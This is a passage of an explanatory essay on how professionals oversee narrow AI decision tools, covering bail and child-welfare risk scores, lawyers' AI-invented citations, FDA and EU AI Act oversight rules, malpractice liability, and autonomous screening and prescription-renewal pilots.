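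They attribute this partly to judges departing from the recommendations systematically, in ways that suggest other aims. Age is the clearest example. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises the score, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who gives a 19-year-old with a high score a short sentence may have predicted his behaviour as well as the tool did. Counting her decision as an error would assume that preventing crime is the only purpose of a sentence.

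The best evidence about bail comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by Kosuke Imai and colleagues. At a defendant's first hearing, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the defendant on a promise to return. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime.

Random assignment partly solves the problem of unseen outcomes, as this invented example shows.

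| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Required to pay cash bail | 200 | 180 |
| Released without cash bail | 800 | 820 |
| Released without cash bail and reoffended | 80 | 85 |

Suppose that *N* people in each group would reoffend if released without cash bail. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge alone required bail from *N* − 80 of them, so 280 − *N* people had to pay bail needlessly. With the score, 265 − *N* people did. The score therefore spared 15 people needless bail and led to five more people reoffending, whatever *N* is. Whether that is better depends on how one weighs a crime against needless bail.

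*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports preliminary data from the real trial, in which the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions and did not substantially change racial differences. There were signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. The analysis also suggested that the tool's recommendations were too severe unless one gives great weight to preventing missed hearings and new crimes.

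A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), notes that the judge in Dane County went against the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, but following them every time would generally have been worse, so the judge's overrides were useful.

These results are typical of the field. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the research and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

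### How discretion can create a disparity

Even if a tool scores two groups identically, judges can create a gap between them by overriding it more often for one group. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants all have low scores, and judges used to require cash bail from 40 in each group. The tool now recommends releasing all of them without cash bail. If judges override it for 30 of the Black defendants and 15 of the white ones, fewer defendants in each group must post bail than before, but there is a new gap of 15 percentage points between the groups.

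In Kentucky, the racial gap in incarceration grew after judges began using risk scores, according to a study by Alex Albright that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in counties with a larger white population also followed the tool more often, so white defendants benefited disproportionately from its lenient recommendations. An audit of the scores alone would have missed both causes.

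In Allegheny, by contrast, overrides made decisions less racially unequal than the tool's recommendations. Discretion can therefore widen or narrow a gap, and an agency needs to record overrides by group to know which it does. Requiring approval for an override, as Allegheny does for its highest scores, may limit unequal treatment, but it also makes mistaken flags harder for screeners to correct.

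### Lawyers and invented citations

Legal research tools answer lawyers' questions in prose and cite court decisions. Most now rely on language models, so they are not narrow tools in the way a mammogram reader is. They are still a useful comparison because their citations are easy to check.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) reports the first preregistered test of the leading AI tools for legal research. These tools search a database of legal documents and give the results to a language model, a method that some vendors had claimed would eliminate invented content. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each *hallucinated* between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did on its own. A hallucination in this study could be a false statement of law or a real case cited for something it does not support. The products have changed since then, so the rates may no longer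 apply.

Courts mostly encounter hallucinations from general chatbots. The researcher Charlotin keeps a public list of court cases involving such hallucinations, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had about 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a vendor's blog. The list includes people who represented themselves, and it depends on readers reporting cases. It shows that the problem is growing, but it doesn't show what share of lawyers fail to check AI output, because nobody counts the briefs that were fine.

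Penalties have become heavier too. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. In the Flycatcher case in New York, a lawyer kept filing false citations after the court had warned him, and in February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in one of the lawyer's briefs did not exist.

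The lawyer skipped a check that was clearly worth the time. If looking up a citation takes a minute, checking that brief would have taken an hour and revealed an invented case about every four minutes. The radiologist in the earlier example needed more than three hours to find each of her tool's errors.

The court records suggest several reasons. One is that some lawyers let the software do the checking. The Flycatcher lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a clerk found invented quotations in a draft, and the lawyer asked a chatbot to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

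Others relied on colleagues. An Illinois court fined a firm $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000 over a brief drafted with ChatGPT. The lawyer who drafted it knew that other partners would review it, but the lead counsel did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* adds that several of the firm's lawyers, including the drafter, had published articles about the dangers of using AI without checking its output. They evidently knew the general risk, which is further reason to doubt that teaching people about AI's weaknesses is enough.

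Chatbots have also changed how lawyers check citations. A lawyer who found a case by searching and reading had confirmed that it existed before she cited it. A chatbot supplies the citation first, so she has to confirm separately that the case exists. An invented citation looks exactly like a real one, and the check is easy to skip when a deadline is close.

Looking up a case shows only that it exists. The lawyer has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. Reading 60 cases at 15 minutes each would take 15 hours, which could use up much of the time the tool saved. Lawyers may therefore learn to catch invented cases but still cite real ones for points those cases do not support.

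### What makes oversight useful?

The professions differ in what the overseer can see besides the tool's output, how much effort a check takes, and whether she learns of her mistakes.

| | Independent information | Cost of checking | Feedback on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-welfare screener | The call and the full records | Time to read the records | Almost none |
| Judge setting bail | The hearing and the case file | Low for the facts, but nobody can check a prediction in advance | Only for people released |
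| Lawyer citing cases | The cases themselves | A minute to confirm that a case exists, longer to read it | Often quick and public, if an opponent or judge notices |
| Radiologist reading mammograms | Mostly the same image the tool used | As long as an unaided reading | Days for false alarms, a year or more for missed cancers |

Independent information explains more than any other factor. It is the best explanation for why the Allegheny screeners did well despite faulty scores, and it may be why the Dane County judge did better than the tool alone. But lawyers have perfect independent information and some never look at it, perhaps because a lawyer with a finished draft has to go and find the cases, whereas a screener reads the referral and records before she runs the tool. Independent information seems to protect best against a tool's errors when people's ordinary work makes them look at it.

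The time that checking takes explains little of the difference between professions, since some lawyers skip even the quickest check, which is looking up the cases they cite. Time probably matters more within a profession. For example, a lawyer with an hour to spare can look up every case in a brief but can't read them all.

Feedback explains even less about who catches an obvious error. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that screeners did not learn what happened to the families they referred or turned away, except in rare cases where a child died. The screeners still resisted many faulty scores. The Flycatcher lawyer got prompt feedback from a judge but repeated the mistake. These comparisons are rough because the Allegheny study included both good and bad decisions, while the list of court cases contains only failures.

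Feedback probably matters more for errors that are not visible in the file. A screener who overrides 100 high-risk flags cannot tell whether her judgement is better than the tool's unless someone tells her what happened to the children. The county could at least send screeners the results of the investigations they ordered. It would be harder to learn what happened to the families they decided not to investigate, including any whose children needed help.

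## Who answers for the outcome, and what does the law ask of the overseer?

When a professional and a tool get a case wrong together, the professional usually has to answer for it. Her employer may have to pay damages too, while a claim against the tool's developer is harder to win. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union rely on her ability to check the tool. But neither the US exemption for decision-support software nor the EU's oversight rules set a standard for how many of the tool's errors she should catch.

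### When US software escapes device regulation

The FDA regulates most software that helps to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software for health professionals. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's non-binding interpretation of the exemption, explains that software must meet four criteria to qualify.

| | The software must | In practice |
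|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | One blood-glucose result is acceptable, but a continuous monitor's readings are not |
| 2 | Display, analyse or print medical information | Diagnoses, test results and clinical guidelines all count |
| 3 | Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | It may rank several treatments, but may not direct or replace her judgement |
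| 4 | Enable her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it | It should describe its data and methods in plain language |

All tools that analyse medical images, including mammogram readers and polyp detectors, fail the first criterion, so they are devices no matter how well their results are explained. The exemption matters for tools that use the text and numbers in a patient's record. If one of these qualifies, the FDA does not check its accuracy before hospitals use it, so catching its errors depends more on the professional.

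To help a doctor review a tool's recommendation, the FDA recommends that developers state which patients the tool is for, what inputs it needs, what data they built it on and how it performed in validation. The FDA also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected values for the patient. The doctor might then notice, for example, that the tool recommended an antibiotic without a recent kidney function test.

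But a doctor who can review a recommendation may not do so. The criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to let doctors do, and the FDA says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases. A tool with an excellent explanation could therefore qualify even if few doctors open the explanation.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, and replaced that version on 29 January. The main passages that lawyers quoted from the 6 January version, on single recommendations and time pressure, also appear in the later one.

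The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options as a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that the FDA still considers such software to fail the third criterion, but no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes this software as "non-device", but the FDA's wording supports Gonzalez and Newberger. The difference matters to developers because the FDA could later decide to enforce the rules. A commentary in the National Law Review adds that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

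There is only weak evidence that a list keeps the doctor thinking, which was presumably the belief behind the old rule. Radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list of five diagnoses than as a single one.

The FDA has also relaxed its treatment of risk scores. It does not intend to regulate software that predicts heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would remain a regulated device.

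The 24-hour distinction is based on time pressure. In 2022 the FDA discussed automation bias under the third criterion, which concerns what the software recommends. It now does so under the fourth, which concerns whether the clinician can check the recommendation. The FDA considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. Software for critical, time-sensitive tasks cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation independently.

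Gonzalez and Newberger note that the move makes little practical difference, since failing either criterion makes software a device. Still, the concern fits better under the fourth criterion, because a doctor might understand everything behind a sepsis score but have no time to review it while the patient's blood pressure is falling. Chen (2026) writes in *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software* that an urgent setting does not by itself rule out an exemption. A program that only retrieves a patient's records in an emergency department could still qualify.

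Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace article from 2004. The FDA could have cited newer medical experiments, so the objection weakens the citation more than the concern. The FDA's more specific claim, that urgency makes automation bias worse, has less support. In the pathology experiment with a ten-second countdown, time pressure moved experts closer to the AI's estimate but did not lead them to adopt its errors more often.

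The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version had argued that it imposed conditions without a clear basis in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA had been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated, a reasonable concern given Epic's first sepsis model.

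### What the EU's AI Act requires

The US exemption rewards developers for making software easy to check. The EU's AI Act instead makes this a duty for all AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
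- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers *deployers*, the organisations that use the system. A hospital using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system endangers patients, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

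"Support" could turn out to be the most demanding requirement in that list. If courts and regulators decide that it includes enough time, a hospital could break the law by giving a competent radiologist more scans than she can properly check. The duty will have very little effect if they decide that a manual and a telephone number are enough.

The duty to enable awareness of automation bias is weaker. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on developers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many examinations a radiologist reads in an hour. Awareness also may not help much, since some of the lawyers whose firm filed invented citations had published articles about that risk.

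The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act does not require a second reader for medical images.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the old and new dates.

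| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in the administration of justice | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's high-risk rules will therefore apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that most such devices count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale, though a few that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside the rules. The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) wanted device law alone to cover AI in medical devices. It may still get much of this, because a Commission proposal from December 2025 would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

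The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty that already applied. Developers and deployers of any AI system previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to support the development of that understanding. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers found the earlier duty too burdensome, especially for small firms. High-risk systems must still have competent, trained overseers.

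### A doctor who can lose either way

To win damages in a US malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have, and that this caused the patient harm. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US doctors, took the position in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI.

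Suppose a sepsis tool flags a 70-year-old woman two days after a hip operation. Her pulse is fast, which her doctor attributes to pain. About one in eight of the tool's alerts is right.

- He follows the alert and gives her a strong antibiotic. She does not have sepsis, and the drug damages her kidneys. Her lawyer argues that he abandoned his own judgement for a score that is usually wrong.
- He overrides the alert and treats her pain. She does have sepsis, and she dies. Her family's lawyer argues that he ignored an explicit warning.

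He knew the same things in both versions. Examining her again and ordering a blood test would be better than either response, but if the result is unclear, he would face the same choice an hour later. In principle, the law protects a reasonable decision that turns out badly, but jurors know the outcome, and the hospital's log records exactly when the warning appeared.

### How mock jurors judged radiologists

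In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked about 1,300 US adults to judge whether a radiologist had met the duty of care. The participants read about a patient who was suing the radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used an AI tool, what the tool had found, and whether participants learned how often it was wrong.

| Share who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
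|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| AI found it, but half of its flags are wrong | 49% | 73% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, they were only slightly more lenient than when there was no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A tool may therefore increase the blame a radiologist gets for wrongly overriding it, without protecting her much when it makes the same mistake she does.

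This gives her a reason to recall women she would otherwise clear. Suppose she clears 200 flagged mammograms, each with a 1% chance of cancer. About two of the women will have cancer, and the records will show that the software flagged what she dismissed. A jury would hear about one of those two women, but not about the 198 she spared a needless recall.

Telling people a tool's error rate partly corrects for this. In the brain-bleed case, telling participants that half the tool's flags were wrong removed its effect on their verdicts. In the cancer case, the effect fell by so little that the change could be due to chance. Someone who dismissed a screening tool's flag would usually have a stronger excuse, since nine in ten flags were false alarms in the earlier mammogram example.

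The participants made their decisions alone after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. The experiment also covered only missed diagnoses, so it cannot show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and caused harm.

In an earlier experiment, Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice before a patient came to harm. Participants judged doctors more favourably if they accepted advice to give standard care than if they rejected it, but rejecting advice to give unusual care brought no similar protection. The safest course for the doctor was to give standard care when the AI recommended it, which may not be what an unusual patient needs.

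### Why claims against developers are harder

A patient can also sue the developer, usually by arguing that the product was defective or lacked adequate warnings. But a wrong output does not prove a defect, because a tool with a stated sensitivity of 90% misses one cancer in ten even when it works as described. So the patient typically has to show that a better design or a clearer warning would have prevented the harm.

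US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Under the *learned intermediary* rule, makers of drugs and medical devices can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. So the more a doctor learns about a tool's weaknesses from the information that the FDA wants developers to provide, the easier it is to argue that she should have caught the tool's error.

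The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for patients to claim compensation. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. Patients do not need to prove negligence, and a court can presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A doctor's failure to catch the error does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, though the developer may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital.

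### Does the overseer protect the system from blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Many accounts blamed the pilots' errors. Elish argues that these accounts overlook how automation had shaped both the pilots' skills and the situation they suddenly faced.

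*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that they depend on oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot provide reliably. Green also thinks the policies make matters worse, because a promise of human oversight can justify using a flawed algorithm and shift responsibility for its failures to front-line staff. The economist Johannes Walter similarly says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Toro-Tobon's *BMJ* article, the source of the earlier thyroid example, applies much the same criticism to medicine.

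The critics are right that naming an overseer does not make a tool safe. Their evidence shows that the value of oversight varies too much for a law to assume it will work. People can still be useful overseers, since the Allegheny screeners resisted many faulty scores and the judge in Dane County did better than the recommendations.

### What a named professional preserves

A named professional has to be able to explain a decision, and a licensing board can discipline her if she was careless. Without that professional, an injured patient's only claim might be against a company whose product worked as described. The professional can also consider facts that the tool lacks, such as a patient's wish to avoid intensive care.

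A human overseer also gives people someone to appeal to. EU data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them, it generally gives people the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. In a 2023 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. Having an employee approve whatever the software recommends may therefore not exempt an organisation from these rules.

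This reply is strongest when the affected person knows that someone has decided against her. A mother under investigation can point out an error in the records and ask a social worker to reconsider. A woman with a wrongly cleared mammogram has no reason to complain until her cancer appears, so a right to contest does little for her. Her safety depends on how well the radiologist and the tool work together, which is what Green doubts.

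The reply also does not settle who should pay for an error. A doctor can explain her decision to a patient and correct it without bearing the whole cost of an error she had little chance of noticing.

### Moving the burden to developers and institutions

One way to divide responsibility is to assign each error to whoever can most easily prevent it. Suppose a software update causes a mammogram tool to miss an extra 30 cancers a year among 200 radiologists. Each radiologist would encounter one of these about every seven years on average, too rarely to recognise a pattern. The developer could discover the problem by running the new version on old mammograms with known results. But if the tool flags a surgical scar that is plainly visible on the image, the radiologist is best placed to reject the flag.

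The law could make the hospital pay for errors regardless of which employee made them. The hospital chooses the tool, the alert threshold and the number of staff, so this would give it a stronger reason to test the tool and give people time to check it. US hospitals are already generally liable for their employees' negligence, but many doctors who work in them are independent contractors. A hospital worried about lawsuits might also press its staff to follow every flag. Small hospitals may be unable to test tools properly, which is an argument for making developers share the cost.

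Hospitals can bargain over liability before they buy an AI tool. In 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha advised them to look closely at contract terms that shift liability from developers to purchasers. A large hospital system may be able to get such terms removed, but a rural clinic has less bargaining power. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers should accept liability for AI that acts alone.

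Green would require a public agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that its staff can oversee it as the policy assumes. The public would review the case before the agency went ahead. For a medical tool, the evidence could include how often professionals correct its errors and how often they overrule it when it is right. This requirement would delay some useful tools. It may be unnecessary if a randomised trial such as MASAI has already shown that patients are no worse off with the tool and its human oversight combined, but few tools have been through such a trial.

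Lawmakers could create a *safe harbour* that protects doctors from personal liability if they followed a tested procedure for using the tool. A radiologist would then have less reason to recall women she believes are healthy. The hospital or the developer would have to compensate patients in her place, because otherwise the safe harbour would move the loss from the doctor to the patient.

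## When can the professional be left out?

A service can stop reviewing a tool's output when reviewers would rarely have corrected it and their time does more good elsewhere. Regulators have allowed this for diabetic eye disease in the United States, and for normal chest X-rays and normal mammograms in Europe. Utah is also testing a system that renews prescriptions.

### Diabetic eye disease

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to check people with diabetes for damage to the retina. Staff at a primary-care clinic photograph both eyes. The software displays an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

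Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the tool on 900 people at ten US primary-care sites and compared its results with those of a specialist reading centre. Among the 819 people whose results they could analyse, sensitivity was 87% and specificity 91%. The original authorisation covered people aged 22 and over with no known retinopathy. It excluded pregnant women and people with symptoms such as blurred vision.

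A tool that nobody checks may still be acceptable if it misses 13% of cases, because the disease usually progresses slowly, the patient should return in a year, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination at all. In a 2024 trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, to an autonomous test at their clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. All were younger than the original authorisation allowed. Within six months, everyone in the first group had been examined, compared with 22% of the second, though the trial did not show that the tool saved anyone's sight.

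The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the tool's diagnoses, as American Medical Association policy recommends for AI that acts alone.

### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes reports for chest X-rays on which it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Medical Brief's *Will AI replace radiologists, or make them even better?* describes ChestLink's 2022 European approval as the first for fully automatic software of this kind.

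In 2023 Louis Plesner and colleagues published an independent test of ChestLink on stored X-rays from 1,529 adults at Danish hospitals. ChestLink classed 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as abnormal and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones. The radiologists' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in only 72% of the abnormal X-rays, although some of the abnormalities they left out may have been too minor to mention.

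Those results are good, but the tool would have saved radiologists only about 8% of their reading. Ten of the 130 X-rays it cleared were abnormal, including one that was critically abnormal. That error rate is high because most of these patients had something wrong with them. At a clinic with healthier patients, the tool could probably clear more X-rays with fewer mistakes among them.

### Normal mammograms

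Vara's certificate covers only organised screening and excludes women with symptoms. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, explains that the software may report examinations it classes as clearly normal, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others. She also points out that Vara's main study, PRAIM, tested a different mode, in which two radiologists read every examination.

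In PRAIM, radiologists found 17 cancers per 100,000 among the examinations that the software had classed as normal. If the autonomous mode clears similar examinations, a service that doesn't read them would lose roughly that many detections. The figure excludes cancers that the radiologists also missed.

Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the autonomous mode immediately, and acknowledges that some national guidelines do not yet permit it. If a programme did adopt it, no radiologist would have decided on the mammograms the tool cleared. A woman whose cancer the tool missed would therefore have to claim against the programme or the company. The EU's new product-liability rules should make a claim against the company easier.

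### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot uses a system from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. The system holds conversations using generative AI, so it is not a narrow tool, but the state has given it a narrow task. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows it to renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

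Patients verify their identity and photograph the old label or pill bottle. The system checks a prescription database for more recent changes, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It refers complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also request a physician. Physician review of the renewals becomes lighter over three phases.

| Patients | What physicians review |
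|---|---|
| First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

(Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the first phase covers 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the signed agreement specifies 250 patients.)

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Without review, the system would therefore have renewed about one in 15 of all requests before getting the information physicians wanted.

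The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports no serious safety incidents and rates disagreements between the system and clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. But it also states that the pilot was still in its first phase, when a licensed practitioner had to authorise every renewal, so the record so far covers only the system with review. The state also does not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

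The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that Utah had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from its list. The state has since approved more pilots. One, from Nolla Health, lets AI prescribe eight acne creams and gels. Physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, and a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews. Nolla met the board before the pilot started.

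Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its system, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue. The state will not discipline clinicians for being the named prescriber on the system's renewals. Michelle Mello of Stanford, cited by TechTarget, still considers the agreement unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients.

### Nine missed cancers against 1,000 hours

Suppose 100,000 women attend breast screening and 600 have cancer. A tool clears 60,000 women, including 18 with cancer, and two radiologists would have found nine of those 18 cancers. Those nine amount to 15 per 100,000 cleared examinations, close to the figure from PRAIM. Suppose also that, among the other 40,000 women, the radiologists find 450 of the 582 cancers and miss 132.

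If nobody reads the cleared examinations, the service misses nine more cancers but saves 120,000 readings, or 1,000 hours at 30 seconds each. The radiologists could spend those hours reading the remaining 40,000 examinations more carefully. To make up for the nine missed cancers, they would need to find at least nine of the 132 they now miss, or about 7%.

| Assumptions | Cancers lost | Cancers gained | Net |
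|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reading finds 10% of the missed cancers | 9 | 13 | +4 |
| Extra reading finds 5% of them | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| The service cuts staff instead | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| Extra reading finds 10%, but the tool clears 36 cancers and radiologists would have found 18 | 18 | 12 | −6 |
| Extra reading finds 10%, but radiologists would have found only 3 of the 18 | 3 | 13 | +10 |

The last row is plausible if the radiologists skim an examination when they can see that the tool has classified it as normal. Removing their check is easier to justify if they do it poorly.

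Only cancers found with the freed time count as a gain from leaving the radiologist out. Vara's safety-net alerts also help radiologists find extra cancers, but a service could use those alerts and still have radiologists read every examination.

Screening more women would probably achieve more than rereading. With the tool, screening 2,000 additional women takes about 1,600 readings and finds about nine cancers. That would make up for the loss using little more than 1% of the freed readings. But it works only if a lack of radiologists limits the programme. If the programme is short of X-ray machines or radiographers to run them, it cannot screen more women by freeing radiologists' time.

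Reading the cleared examinations also does some harm. In PRAIM, radiologists referred about 5% of such examinations to a consensus conference, which here would mean 3,000 discussions. If one in five of those led to a recall, 600 women would come back for more tests to find cancer in nine of them.

The service could also keep one radiologist on the cleared examinations. If that radiologist would find seven of the nine cancers, going from two radiologists to one would miss two cancers, and going from one to none would miss the other seven. Each step would save 60,000 readings. A service that needs to save only 60,000 should keep one radiologist.

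### Conditions for removing review

The example suggests a general rule. Removing review is worthwhile if

harm the reviewer would have prevented < harm the reviewer would have caused + good done with the freed time

The left side is small if the tool rarely errs or the reviewer rarely notices when it does. The central condition is therefore *a reviewer who adds little*. It requires only that the professional would seldom improve on the tool's answers in the cases the tool decides alone, even if the tool is not better than her overall.

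Estimating the left side requires an error rate measured in the local population. In the table, doubling the number of cancers the tool wrongly clears turns a gain of four into a loss of six. Older scanners or a different mix of women could cause that doubling, and an average from another country would not reveal it.

*A narrow question* makes that measurement possible, because every answer is either right or wrong. The tool's question must also be the whole question the professional was answering. Screening mammography comes close, since the radiologist is looking for little besides breast cancer. A chest X-ray could show dozens of conditions, which helps explain why ChestLink cleared so few. The retinal tool checks for one disease and may miss others that an eye specialist would notice, so a negative result does not replace a full eye examination.

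Renewing a prescription is a less narrow task than it looks because it can require checking the patient's health. In Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacist points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but Doctronic's system cannot. The original list of drugs also included blood thinners and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms. Renewing those safely depends on test results, which the patient may not remember correctly.

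*Someone must notice errors in time* to limit the harm. A patient whose prescription was wrongly renewed has at most 90 days' supply, and the pharmacist may notice the mistake sooner. A woman whose mammogram was wrongly cleared may not find out for two years. Because their errors can go unnoticed for so long, mammogram tools need a lower error rate and better monitoring.

The final condition is *a fallback to a person* when the tool is unsure, the input is poor or the patient asks for one. Vara's monitoring software, ATMON, adds a fallback for whole sites by tracking changes in equipment and performance and returning a site to full reading if they move outside set limits. In the example, that would mean an extra 10,000 readings a month. A service that had cut its staff after adopting the tool could not handle the extra readings, so it would have to delay results or keep using a tool it no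 longer trusted.

### Radiologists' objections and staff shortages

In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that it was "premature" to consider approving autonomous radiology tools. They doubted that the agency could assure the tools' safety without much more testing and monitoring. The retinal tool was already on the market, but it performs a simpler task than most radiology tools would. The objection supports the condition about local error rates. A European certificate alone does not resolve the objection, because it cannot show how the tool performs at a particular clinic.

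In *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, Seth objects that radiologists interpret images in light of a patient's history and symptoms, and that removing them leaves nobody clearly accountable. Seth is a radiologist who works for Rad AI, whose products assist radiologists. The need to consider history and symptoms is a good reason to keep a radiologist for hospital chest X-rays, where the same shadow can mean different things in different patients. It matters less for mammograms of women without symptoms, particularly if the tool can compare earlier mammograms, as Vara says its software does.

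His second point requires a contract, signed before the tool is used, that specifies who will compensate patients. Keeping a radiologist involved in 60,000 examinations mainly so that someone is accountable would be an expensive substitute for it.

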